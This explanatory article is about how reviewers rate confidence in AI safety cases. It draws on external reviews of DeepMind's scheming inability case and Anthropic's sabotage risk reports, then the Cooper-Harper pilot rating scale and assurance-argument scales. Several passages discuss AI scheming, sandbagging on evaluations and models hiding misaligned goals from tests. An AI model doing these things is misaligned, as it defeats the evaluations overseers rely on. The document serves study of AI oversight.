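# Structured confidence ratings from reviewers of AI safety cases

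## What the reviewer of a safety case is asked to judge

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write safety cases for railways, nuclear plants, military equipment, cars and oil rigs, often because a technical standard or contract requires it. In the past few years, developers of the most capable AI models have begun to write them too. A reviewer who did not write the case then has to tell a decision-maker how much confidence to place in it. Two reviewers of the same case may give very different answers. Rating scales, elicited probabilities, panels and calibration tests are attempts to make these answers repeatable and checkable.

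A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments that connect the evidence to the claims. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. In assurance engineering, a *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the argument connecting them. A *residual doubt* is a defeater that nobody could remove and that the developer openly accepts as a remaining risk. A reviewer's *confidence* is how strongly they believe, based on the case presented, that a claim is true.

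### DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which an AI model covertly pursues objectives that its developers did not intend. They argued that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro, in internal use, lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. Safety engineers call this an inability argument. It is attractive because showing that a model is too weak to act on bad aims is much easier than proving that its aims are good.

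*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument that rests on two claims. The *necessity claim* is that a misaligned model needs two things to cause severe harm, namely stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of what it is and of the circumstances in which it runs. The *inability claim* is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. A reviewer who accepts both claims has to accept the conclusion that the model cannot cause severe harm through scheming, so the reviewer mostly has to decide how far to believe each claim.

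The inability claim holds if the model lacks either stealth or awareness, so either set of tests can support it. Suppose a reviewer gives a 20% chance that the model has the stealth and a 20% chance that it has the awareness. If the two were independent, the chance that it has both would be only 4%. But a model that deliberately underperforms on tests (known as sandbagging) could invalidate both sets of results, and the chance that it has both could then be as high as 20%. Barrett and colleagues object that DeepMind gave no proof that sandbagging was absent.

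The branches rest on different kinds of evidence. DeepMind tested the inability claim with behavioural evaluations on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real thing, and released the evaluations openly. It relied on judgement for the necessity claim. It cited two sources as expert consensus that severe harm requires situational awareness. For stealth, it argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled human employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI system under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. DeepMind labelled this support "threat modelling and examples", but Barrett and colleagues found no formal threat model or worked example behind it and called it an intuitive analogy.

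The reviewers also looked for counter-examples to the necessity claim. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost more than $460 million. Both incidents resulted from access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary controls, without anyone hiding anything. They were accidents, but a saboteur could cause harm the same way and pass it off as an accident. This is a fair objection to the necessity claim, but only the CrowdStrike case fully supports it. Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single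 incident.

The reviewers had to set the threshold themselves because the case did not define "severe harm". It was also unclear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. Such gaps make ratings hard to compare. One reviewer may have in mind a research tool and a billion-dollar loss, and another a company-wide system and any serious accident. If they then disagree about DeepMind's conclusion, they have rated different claims, and training them to use a scale will not resolve the disagreement.

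### Risk, confidence and certainty

The level of risk that a developer claims is different from the reviewer's confidence in that claim, and both are different from the reviewer's certainty about their own rating. The three are easy to confuse because people describe them all with the same words, such as "low", "high" and "likely".

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox et al., 2025) uses the example of a weather forecaster to distinguish risk from confidence. The forecaster predicts that it will be sunny all day tomorrow. Such forecasts have failed one time in twenty, so if that record is a guide to the future, the forecaster can be 95% confident in this one. The 95% describes the reliability of the forecasting, not the weather. In a safety case, the forecast corresponds to the claim that deployment poses no unacceptable risk, and the 95% corresponds to the reviewer's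 confidence in that claim.

The forecast may itself contain a probability, which can confuse readers. A developer can claim that a system poses no cyber risk, or that the chance of damage above some number of billions of dollars is no more than some small percentage. The second claim is weaker and easier to support, so a reviewer may reasonably have more confidence in it, although it allows for more risk. Readers therefore learn very little from a rating of "90% confident" unless they know the exact claim.

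The analogy is imperfect because nobody has a record of hundreds of AI safety cases and their outcomes, whereas a forecaster finds out every evening whether the day was sunny. The figure that corresponds to the 95% therefore has to come from judgement.

A reviewer's confidence in a claim is also distinct from their certainty about that rating. A reviewer might give DeepMind's necessity claim 70% after an afternoon's reading and know that another week could move the figure to 40% or 90%. A second reviewer might arrive at 70% after three months and expect it to stay there. A decision-maker who hears only the 70% cannot tell that more review would be worthwhile for the first reviewer but probably not for the second.

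A reviewer may also need to judge whether a claim is true separately from whether the safety case supports it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, reached different answers to these questions when it reviewed part of a risk report by Anthropic. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development in any field was very low. METR thought the supporting staff survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own tests of the model, and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field, pointed the same way. A single confidence rating could not have recorded both that the claim was probably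 true and that the case for it was inadequate.

### Reliability, validity and calibration

In the terms used to study measurement, a good set of ratings is reliable, valid and calibrated. Ratings are *reliable* when they repeat, either between reviewers or for one reviewer on two occasions. For example, two people who read DeepMind's stealth results separately would both call the support for the inability claim weak. Ratings are *valid* when they measure what they are meant to measure, so they should fall if someone deletes a crucial test from the case and stay the same if someone improves the layout. They are *calibrated* when a reviewer's stated confidence matches how often the reviewer is right, so that about 80% of the claims given 80% confidence turn out to be true.

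A panel can have one of these properties without the others. Five reviewers who like tidy diagrams might give high marks to any case that contains them. Their ratings would be consistent, but would measure how tidy the diagrams are instead of how sound the case is. If the reviewers also put 95% confidence on every claim in a tidy case, and half of those claims proved false, they would be badly calibrated as well.

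Reviewers can be calibrated without agreeing with each other. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 100 claims are true. Reviewer A rates every claim at 50% and is perfectly calibrated. Reviewer B gives 80% to 50 claims, 40 of which are true, and 20% to the other 50, 10 of which are true. B is also perfectly calibrated, but A and B differ by 30 percentage points on every claim. Calibration is not enough to make ratings useful, since A's ratings don't help a decision-maker tell true claims from false ones. The same would be true of a panel of reviewers like A, even though they would be calibrated and agree with each other.

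Validity depends on reliability more than the reverse. If a reviewer's grade for the same case changes a lot from week to week, it cannot measure the case's quality very well. The average grade from many such reviewers might still track quality if some grade too high and others too low.

### Who reviews AI safety cases, and in what form

Anthropic's risk reports are in substance safety cases, since they present claims, arguments and evidence about the danger its models pose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned autonomous actions by the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic released the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

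METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) set a pattern for later reviews. For each major claim, METR considered whether Anthropic had explained its evidence clearly, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR itself agreed. It graded clarity and reasoning as sufficient, non-critical or critical. For agreement it used phrases such as "agree" and "mostly agree", and the tables contain no probabilities. METR also sorted its objections by severity. During the exchange with Anthropic, the counts fell from 17 minor and 6 significant issues in an earlier version of the review to 9 minor and 3 significant in the published one, partly because Anthropic had revised its report.

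In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* applied nearly the same form to Claude Opus 4.6, renaming the middle grade "significant issue(s)". Anthropic had made eight claims, each stating that a particular route to sabotage adds little risk. METR agreed with five and mostly agreed with the other three. It marked itself "uncertain" on a more basic claim, that the model is very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It still agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

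This is far more informative than a bare endorsement, and reviewers rarely show their reasoning claim by claim. But the scale has a flaw. METR defines a critical issue as one severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion, so a reviewer who agrees with the conclusion for reasons outside the report can never give that grade, however poor the argument. METR's objections to the research-automation report, discussed above, would have been hard to record on such a scale. METR called them "significant", although without outside evidence they would probably have led it to reject the conclusion.

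The words used for risk are also imprecise. In its 2025 review, METR agreed in the summary that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was "low", and in the body that the risk from internal use was "very low". Less than a year later, Anthropic changed its own rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and treated this as a real change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also bases some verbal ratings on others. It rates severe, pervasive and so far unknown misalignment "very unlikely" on the basis of four supporting claims, two that it is "unlikely" and two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one if they are largely independent. To check whether these four do, a reviewer needs to know roughly what numbers the words stand for and how much the reasons overlap.

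What reviewers may see and publish varies between engagements. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR had much deeper access for two publications of 5 November 2026. It studied internal data over about 11 weeks, interviewed staff and took no payment, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October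 2026* (2026) also reports that much of the confidential evidence allowed several readings, and that both the reviewers and Anthropic's researchers were significantly uncertain about it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. KSL reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that this makes METR's work harder to check. It also prevents a second team from repeating the judgement from the same material, which would be the most direct test of its reliability.

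In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators fuller access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported in October that a METR team had begun to receive access like that of employees, and that the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture would also act as evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says the team has six people, who may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. McCandlish described the November assessment as separate from this arrangement.

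Barrett and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's case outside any such arrangement. Most of them belong to Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, and they spent about four person-months on the published paper, with little contact with DeepMind. They graded the test evidence in words and found only weak support for the claim that the model lacks the abilities that matter in deployment. They did not rate their confidence in the case as a whole. They thought such a rating is most useful once the logic is sound and the developer has dealt with the defeaters, and they judged that DeepMind's case had not reached that point.

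These reviews depend on company policy, promises and outside initiative. Anthropic wrote its pilot report as practice for possible obligations under its own safety policy. Signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged in September 2026 to work with external auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. The reviewer's rating would matter more in an audit required by law, because a developer could contest it and a regulator would have to defend it. Older industries have long faced that pressure.

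### What assurance practitioners do

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases, mainly in conventional safety engineering. (An assurance case is the general form of a safety case and may also concern security or reliability.) The participants averaged 16 years in systems assurance, and 16 of them had served as reviewers. Nine had worked on cases in the car industry (a category that included autonomous vehicles) and six on cases in defence. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks, and 13 were in North America, so the counts can't be generalised to the whole profession. The study did not examine safety cases for frontier AI models.

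All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent reviewers. Twelve had used defeaters, and one of them recalled that the first systematic search for doubts found about 25 problems that earlier safety cases for the same product had missed. Nine used checklists, often drawn from a technical standard. Five described checking an argument step by step to see whether each group of claims supported the claim above it.

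Many published methods assign a probability or similar value to each part of an argument and use these values to calculate confidence in the top claim. Only two participants had used one on a real system. Thirteen had a negative opinion of such methods and one had a positive opinion. Some of their reasons were practical. One published method requires four numbers for every item at the base of the argument and three for every claim above, and an industrial case can have 500 nodes. Ten participants thought the results would be hard to interpret. The researchers asked, for example, whether a result of 0.82 would be enough to deploy a system, and whether 0.87 would be. One participant expected that anyone who told a regulator "86% confidence" would have to prove it. Some thought that giving a number with no basis is worse than giving none, because people trust numbers.

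Nine participants worried that both qualitative and quantitative assessments are subjective, in that different practitioners tend to reach different results, so the interviews don't show that words are better than numbers. Diemert and colleagues had the same problem in their own work. Two of them separately labelled the interview transcripts using a shared list of codes, and at the most detailed level they agreed on 57% of the labels on average. After they met and discussed their differences, agreement rose to 97%.

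## The Cooper-Harper scale: how test pilots turn an opinion into a rating

In the 1950s and 1960s, flight-test engineers had the same trouble with subjective judgements that assurance practitioners describe. A pilot's opinion was often the best evidence they had about how an aircraft flew, but laboratories used different scales, and pilots understood words such as "acceptable" differently. The Cooper-Harper scale, introduced in 1969, gave the field a common set of ten ratings, which a pilot reaches through three yes-or-no questions. The evidence on how well it works comes from aircraft and flight simulators, not from safety cases.

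Cooper and Harper (1969), in *The Use of Pilot Rating in the Evaluation of Aircraft Handling Qualities*, defined handling qualities as the characteristics that govern how easily and precisely a pilot can do the tasks that an aircraft's role requires. George Cooper worked at NASA's Ames Research Center and Robert Harper at Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. They explained that engineers could not simply measure how accurately a pilot flew, because a good pilot can get much the same result from a bad aircraft as from a good one by working harder. A record of the flight path would not show that extra work, which leaves the pilot less attention for navigation, the radio or an emergency.

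Counting the pilot's control movements doesn't solve this, because it leaves out mental effort. The count can also fall as the aircraft gets harder to fly. Bailey, Jackson and colleagues (2009), in *Cooper-Harper Experience Report for Spacecraft Handling Qualities Applications*, point out that pilots often make smaller inputs when an aircraft responds late, to avoid setting off an oscillation.

Cooper had already published a scale in 1957, but its grades combined how pleasant the aircraft was, whether the pilot could complete the mission or at least land, and whether stabilising equipment had failed. A rival scale from Cornell was simpler, but it used "fair" for two grades and "bad" for two others. The 1969 scale dropped equipment failures from the grades and came with a definition of every important term.

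### Three questions and ten ratings

The pilot first decides whether the aircraft is controllable. If it isn't, the rating is 10. If it is, the pilot decides whether adequate performance is attainable with a tolerable workload. If it isn't, the rating is 7, 8 or 9. If it is, the pilot decides whether the aircraft is satisfactory without improvement. The rating is 1, 2 or 3 if it is, and 4, 5 or 6 if it isn't. Within each group of three, the pilot picks the rating whose description fits best.

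| Rating | Level | The aircraft | What it demands of the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Excellent | Desired performance with no need to compensate |
| 2 | 1 | Good, negligible deficiencies | Desired performance with no need to compensate |
| 3 | 1 | Fair, some mildly unpleasant deficiencies | Minimal compensation for desired performance |
| 4 | 2 | Minor but annoying deficiencies | Moderate compensation for desired performance |
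| 5 | 2 | Moderately objectionable deficiencies | Considerable compensation for adequate performance |
| 6 | 2 | Very objectionable but tolerable deficiencies | Extensive compensation for adequate performance |
| 7 | 3 | Major deficiencies | Adequate performance out of reach with tolerable compensation, but control not in question |
| 8 | 3 | Major deficiencies | Considerable compensation to keep control |
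| 9 | 3 | Major deficiencies | Intense compensation to keep control |
| 10 | none | Major deficiencies | Loss of control during part of the operation |

*Compensation* is the extra effort and attention a pilot needs to maintain a given standard of flying despite the aircraft's deficiencies. *Workload* is the pilot's total mental and physical effort, including what the task would demand even in a faultless aircraft. The *Levels* are a coarser grouping that engineers use in specifications. Level 1 is satisfactory, Level 2 has deficiencies that warrant improvement, and Level 3 has deficiencies that require it.

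The scale uses everyday words in narrower senses. "Controllable" means that the pilot can keep control while doing the job, so a fighter pilot who can keep control only by dropping every other duty should answer "no". "Satisfactory" means good enough that the pilot wouldn't ask for a change, even if it isn't perfect. Cooper and Harper replaced "acceptable" with "tolerable" because readers kept confusing the pilot's own verdict with official acceptance standards.

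The questions matter most at the boundaries between groups. The descriptions on either side of each boundary (3 and 4, 6 and 7, 9 and 10) are close, and Cooper and Harper warned that pilots could not choose between them from the descriptions alone. They allowed half ratings such as 4½, which show that a pilot was reluctant to choose either neighbouring rating. But they discouraged 3½, 6½ and 9½, because a pilot who gives one of these has avoided choosing a group.

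### Rating a landing

Pilots need defined limits to judge whether performance is "desired" or "adequate". Bailey and colleagues give limits for an offset landing. The pilot approaches parallel to the runway but 250 to 300 feet to one side of its centreline, then sidesteps at a height of about 200 feet to line up and land. The pilot must therefore steer actively close to the ground, which exposes faults that a straight approach could hide.

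For desired performance, the aircraft has to touch down 1,000 to 1,500 feet past the start of the runway, within 10 feet of the centreline, while sinking at less than 4 feet per second. It must also avoid pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses reinforce each other. Adequate performance allows touchdown at 750 to 2,250 feet, within 27 feet of the centreline, while sinking at up to 7 feet per second.

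Suppose a pilot touches down at 1,900 feet, 15 feet off the centreline, sinking at 5 feet per second. All three figures are outside the desired limits but within the adequate ones. The pilot had control throughout and found the workload heavy but tolerable, so the rating is no worse than 6. The pilot tried for desired performance but could not reach it, so the aircraft is not satisfactory without improvement. Rating 4 requires desired performance, so the rating is 5 if the compensation was considerable and 6 if it was extensive.

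In a second aircraft, the same pilot touches down at 1,300 feet, 6 feet off the centreline, sinking at 3 feet per second. These figures meet the desired limits, but they don't guarantee a rating of 3 or better. If the landing took moderate compensation, the rating is 4. If it took more effort than the pilot considers tolerable, the rating is 7, even though the landing looked perfect from the ground. Other people can check the performance against the limits, but the workload assessment still depends on the pilot.

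### How engineers make ratings comparable

When pilots disagreed widely, Cooper and Harper usually traced the disagreement to incomplete preparation of the test. They therefore put most of their effort into the procedure around the scale, but many later users ignored that procedure. The back of the original card defined terms such as "compensation" and "workload". Bailey and colleagues report that the back was lost over the years while the front became an international standard. They recommend that engineers review the definitions with every pilot before the test, and that the same engineers give every briefing so that the explanations stay consistent.

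The pilot also needs to know exactly what to accomplish and under what conditions, including the weather, the displays and any failed equipment. *Handling Qualities*, a handbook chapter from the Society of Flight Test Engineers, calls for repeatable tasks that require control inputs often enough to stress the system. Time limits help keep the task demanding. A pilot who flies a poor aircraft up to a refuelling tanker may slow down to gain time, which hides the defect unless the engineers have set the closing speed in advance.

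New evaluators need practice with good, bad and middling aircraft before their ratings count, and some programmes also let pilots fly a familiar aircraft in the simulator first. Inexperienced evaluators tend to blame themselves for a poor landing when the aircraft is at fault. Pilots also avoid giving a 1 in case the next aircraft is better. Engineers have to explain that the rating is absolute. It describes how well one aircraft suits one task, so any number of aircraft can deserve a 1.

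A pilot usually makes one practice run and two runs for the record, and may ask for a third recorded run if the first two differ. The engineers don't tell the pilot the engineering details of the version being flown, because a pilot who knows that they have just altered the controls may look for the effect. They repeat about 10 to 20% of the evaluations, also blind, to check whether the pilot gives the same rating again. Afterwards they reveal what each version was and discuss the results.

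Cooper and Harper regarded the rating as shorthand and the pilot's comments as the fuller result. A designer who sees a rating of 5 knows that something is wrong, but needs the comments to know where to look. The pilot might report, for example, that the nose keeps rising after they stop pulling. Comments can also show that a pilot objected to the simulator or misunderstood the mission, in which case the rating doesn't measure what the engineers intended. Pilots have to record their comments during the run or straight after it, since they soon forget the details. Cooper and Harper found that engineers neglected comments more often than any other evidence, because comments were bulky and hard to analyse.

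### Rating only what the pilot flew

No test fully reproduces real flight. A simulator may lack the motion or turbulence, and it always lacks the danger. Engineers therefore have to decide whether pilots should rate the simulated task or predict how the real aircraft would behave. Bailey and colleagues recommend rating the simulated task, on the rule that "the best extrapolation is no extrapolation". Pilots who extrapolate imagine the missing parts differently, so their ratings diverge for reasons unrelated to the aircraft.

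Harper and Cooper had made the opposing case in a 1984 lecture, which Bailey and colleagues quote. They asked who would extrapolate if the pilot didn't, and with what credentials. An engineer may be able to correct for a delay in the simulator's picture, but a test pilot knows much more about landing in bad weather at night. Their 1969 report had let the experimenter choose between a rating confined to the task and one for a whole phase of flight. A task rating is cleaner, but can be too lenient if the task omits the most difficult conditions. A rating for the whole phase uses the pilot's experience, but the pilot may overlook a problem or judge too harshly. Harper and Cooper insisted that everyone agree beforehand which kind of rating they wanted.

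Cooper and Harper said that a pilot rating an aircraft with a failed system should normally treat the failure as lasting for the whole task and leave its likelihood to someone else. Otherwise one pilot may give a dangerous failure a mild rating because it is rare, while another gives it a severe rating because it is dangerous, and nobody can later separate likelihood from severity in the ratings.

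Cooper and Harper also offered a separate grade for the pilot's confidence in the rating. Class A meant relatively high confidence, Class B moderate confidence, and Class C minimum confidence because the pilot had to extrapolate a great deal. A pilot could report a 4 and separately note that the simulation was too crude to support it well. Cooper and Harper stopped short of recommending the grade, and they warned that it must not influence the rating.

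The Space Shuttle's 1977 landing tests show that an easy task can fail to expose faults. The first four landings, on a dry lakebed, were uneventful. On the fifth, the pilot was aiming for a point about 5,000 feet along a concrete runway, thought he would overshoot it and tried to correct. This set off an oscillation in pitch seven seconds before touchdown, then one in roll, and the Shuttle bounced and skipped along the runway. Pilots could have rated the lakebed landings accurately without predicting any of this. Banning extrapolation keeps ratings consistent, but it is safe only if engineers also choose tasks hard enough to expose the faults.

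### Why the scale is ordinal

The ratings are ordered, but nobody has shown that the steps between them are equal. The step from 1 to 2 separates an excellent aircraft from a good one, while the step from 9 to 10 separates an aircraft the pilot can barely control from one the pilot loses control of. Proving that the steps are equal would require an independent measure of handling quality, and Cooper and Harper knew of none. They accepted the scale as ordinal and warned that engineers would be tempted to do arithmetic that the scale could not support.

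McDonnell (1968), in *Pilot Rating Techniques for the Estimation and Evaluation of Handling Qualities*, tried to relate the ordinal ratings to a linear scale. Cooper replied that the main argument for a linear scale was that it would allow averaging, and that engineers would do better to read the pilots' comments and find out why they differed. Other researchers later linked the ratings to the probability of losing control. Bailey and colleagues find this link intuitive and useful for persuading managers, but difficult to prove from ordinal ratings and small samples.

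Official standards differ on how to combine pilots' ratings. United States military guidance for fixed-wing aircraft uses the median, which suits an ordinal scale, and sets the limit for Level 1 at 3.5. The Army's helicopter standard applies the same limit to the arithmetic mean of at least three pilots' ratings. If three pilots give ratings of 3, 3 and 5, the median is 3, which meets the limit for Level 1, but the mean is about 3.7, which puts the aircraft in Level 2. The fixed-wing guidance also requires that the pilots' comments describe nothing worse than mildly unpleasant deficiencies, so the dissenting pilot could still prevent a Level 1 grade.

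### How much pilots disagree

Pilots can disagree even after good preparation. Bailey and colleagues describe a 1981 programme in which some versions of an aircraft rolled very abruptly. Pilots could still achieve desired performance if they moved the controls smoothly and deliberately. Some rated these versions 4 because they had done so with moderate compensation, while others rated them 7 because they found the abruptness so objectionable that it required improvement. An average of 5.5 would have suggested that desired performance was out of reach, which neither group believed.

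Bailey and colleagues defend both ratings as accurate reports on the aircraft. The 4 follows directly from the three questions. The 7 is harder to reach, because a pilot who achieved desired performance must say that even adequate performance was not attainable with a tolerable workload. That makes sense if the pilot considers the constant care intolerable. A pilot might also skip the question and choose the label "deficiencies require improvement" directly. In either case, the engineers learned from the disagreement that the aircraft had a fault that only some pilots could tolerate.

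Cooper and Harper noticed that some pilots answered the questions in order while others looked for the description they liked best. In 1989 Wilson and Riley tried to remove this variation with a computer program that showed only the part of the scale still open after the pilot's previous answers. According to Bailey and colleagues, experienced pilots didn't necessarily like the program, because they wanted to compare descriptions across the whole scale. Bailey and colleagues say that following the questions in order reduces variability, but they give no figures for the program's effect, and they recommend showing experienced pilots the whole card. This is weak evidence for forcing pilots to follow the questions in order. With the abruptly rolling aircraft, doing so might have produced more agreement on a rating of 4 and hidden the fact that some pilots saw a major defect.

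More recent studies do give figures. Scroggs, Dronfield and Smith (2023), in *Inter- and Intra- Pilot Rating Variability during Dynamic Interface Simulations*, analysed a large number of simulated helicopter landings on ships. Many runs differed only slightly in wind, and several repeated earlier conditions. Most of the standard deviations were between 0.2 and 0.8. That sounds small on a ten-point scale, but the pilots very rarely gave a 1 or anything from 7 to 10, so they were in effect using five grades. For an aircraft near the boundary between Levels 1 and 2, a spread of 0.8 is enough to put one run on each side. Scroggs and colleagues recommend repeating test conditions often enough to have confidence in the result. (A standard deviation itself assumes equal steps, so it is only a rough guide here.)

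The spread was much wider in a simulator study at the University of São Paulo. Turazza, Macedo and Bidinotto, in *Handling Qualities Rating Scale*, had six experienced test pilots fly a simulated Boeing 777 through emergencies such as engine failure and icing. Pilots flying the same scenario gave one task ratings from 2 to 9. Ratings for another task ranged from 2 to 7, although no pilot's flight data crossed any of the limits used to detect loss of control. Turazza and colleagues question whether the scale is reliable enough for certification, and suggest developing a tool based on data science and AI.

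Their experiment was a hard test of the scale because the pilots were free to try different control strategies, the simulator gave no force feedback through the controls, and the icing model was only an approximation. Bailey and colleagues would expect a wide spread of ratings under such conditions. They point out that in an offset landing, a pilot who corrects the offset gently may never encounter a fault that a more aggressive pilot triggers at once. Engineers who want consistent ratings therefore have to specify how quickly to make the correction, while those searching for hidden faults should let pilots vary their technique and accept the spread.

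But differences in technique can't explain all of the variation in ratings. Turazza and colleagues gave every pilot the same briefing procedure and starting conditions, yet some pilots who used the same strategy still gave ratings in different categories. On an instrument approach with a weakened elevator, a single pilot reported a high workload. The researchers attributed this to how the pilot perceived the workload rather than to any particular way of flying, so a tighter task definition would not have removed the difference.

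### One number or several

Critics also object that a single rating hides which handling qualities led to it. In *A psychometric approach to the development of a multidimensional scale*, Payne and Harris (2000) asked 141 test pilots to assess their aircraft in seven common manoeuvres, and used statistical analysis to identify five stable dimensions of handling qualities. Together these were strongly related to Cooper-Harper ratings, but which dimensions mattered depended on the manoeuvre. A rating of 5 may therefore reflect different problems in different tasks.

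*The Cranfield aircraft handling qualities rating scale* (2000) presents an alternative with several dimensions. It combines ideas from the Cooper-Harper scale and the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration separately. In simulator trials of refuelling and landing, Cranfield ratings correlated highly with Cooper-Harper ratings, were more consistent when pilots repeated them, and gave more information about what was wrong. However, the trials were part of the scale's own development and covered only those two kinds of task.

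Defenders of the older scale would answer that a pilot's comments already identify the problem. This answers the complaint about diagnosis if engineers collect and read the comments, but it doesn't make the rating more repeatable. Bailey and colleagues also argue that the scale's flaws are minor compared with badly defined tasks and don't outweigh its universal acceptance. That acceptance isn't evidence of reliability, but it has practical value. NASA's docking studies for the Gemini spacecraft in the 1960s used Cooper's earlier scale, and Bailey and colleagues say that no one can convert those ratings into Cooper-Harper ratings. Another change of scale would likewise prevent engineers from comparing new ratings with decades of earlier results.

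### Grades for certification

Regulators need fewer distinctions than designers do, so the United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses three grades that roughly follow the Cooper-Harper tree: satisfactory, adequate and controllable. The grade an aircraft must achieve depends on the turbulence, how close the aircraft is to its design limits and any failure in the flight controls. The FAA accepts lower grades for rarer combinations of these conditions.

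According to Bailey and colleagues, a condition counts as probable if it occurs more than about once in 100,000 flight hours, and as improbable if it is rarer than that but more frequent than once in a billion. In normal flight and light turbulence, handling must be satisfactory under probable conditions and at least adequate under improbable ones. The FAA disregards combinations rarer than once in a billion flight hours.

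For example, a control failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per flight hour is a probable condition during normal flight, so the aircraft must be satisfactory in light turbulence and adequate in moderate turbulence. The FAA also assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to flying at the edge of the design limits. If the two are independent, the chance of the failure occurring there is 1 in 100 million, and the aircraft need only be controllable in light turbulence. Moderate turbulence has a probability of 1 in 100, which makes the combination of all three rarer than 1 in a billion, so the FAA does not require a test.

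This division of labour follows Cooper and Harper's advice on extrapolation, since the pilot judges how the aircraft handles and someone else works out how often the situation will arise. But the FAA's guidance doesn't specify how many pilots must take part in the judgement, or whether they should give full Cooper-Harper ratings before choosing one of the three grades. In practice, the FAA's test pilots usually reach a consensus.

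A rating also differs from a decision to buy or approve. Cooper and Harper recall an airline pilot who helped evaluate a transport aircraft's landing approach. He rated some versions 5 and 6, which meant they were tolerable for the job, but later remarked that his airline would accept nothing worse than 4½. His ratings were based on what a pilot could manage, but in the later remark he was speaking for the airline's management. Both standards may be reasonable, but a rating that mixes them is of little use to anyone else.

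### Scales descended from Cooper-Harper

Other scales use the same structure for different judgements. The Bedford workload scale, developed at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Bedford, England, keeps the tree and the ten ratings but measures only workload. Pilots decide whether they could complete the task, whether the workload was tolerable and whether it was satisfactory without reduction. They then choose a rating largely by how much spare capacity they had for other work. The Controller Acceptance Rating Scale adapts the tree for air traffic controllers trying out new tools or procedures, who judge whether the system is safe, adequate and satisfactory.

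Such adaptations can go wrong. In *Interpreted Cooper-Harper for Broader Use*, Green, Andrews and Gallagher complain that people evaluating whole crews and their equipment frequently misuse or overlook the original scale, and that various other scales have been developed in its place. The three questions are easy to copy, but the limits for "adequate performance" on a landing are in feet and feet per second. Anyone who applies the tree to something else, including a safety argument, must decide what should replace those limits.

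## Forced-choice scales for claims and evidence

Rating scales for safety arguments define their grades in words because an argument, unlike an aircraft landing, has no physical measurement to compare with numerical limits. The reviewer has to pick one of the grades, which makes the rating a forced choice. Most of these scales come from conventional engineering, and there is little evidence on how well any of them works.

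### A verdict and the confidence in it

Cyra and Górski (2011), in *Support for Argument Structures Review and Assessment*, ask the assessor for two answers about each item at the base of an argument. The first is a verdict of "acceptable", "tolerable", "opposable" or "rejectable". The second is the assessor's confidence in that verdict, on six levels from "for sure" down to "lack of confidence". A complete rating might be "with high confidence tolerable".

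If there is no relevant evidence for or against the item, the assessor rates it "lack of confidence" and stops. Otherwise the assessor weighs the supporting evidence against the opposing evidence and picks a verdict, then picks a confidence level based on how much more evidence it would take to be sure of that verdict. Four verdicts and six confidence levels would make 24 ratings, but a verdict without evidence is meaningless, so the four combinations at the lowest level merge into one, leaving 21.

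In this scheme, confidence depends on how complete the evidence is, so it resembles a reviewer's certainty about their own rating rather than how strongly they believe the claim. Cyra and Górski's examples come from a system that provides personalised health services. Its developers state that the connected devices comply with the European Medical Devices Directive. If the evidence shows compliance well but the devices are not yet formally certified, the rating is "with very high confidence acceptable". If substantial but incomplete evidence shows that the devices fail one significant requirement, the rating is "with high confidence opposable".

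The developers also assume that patients won't deliberately enter false data. An assessor who has considered every relevant situation and thinks the assumption could fail in some of them rates it "for sure tolerable". On a single scale, this would probably be a middling grade, and a decision-maker might ask for more research. The separate confidence rating, "for sure", shows that more research wouldn't help.

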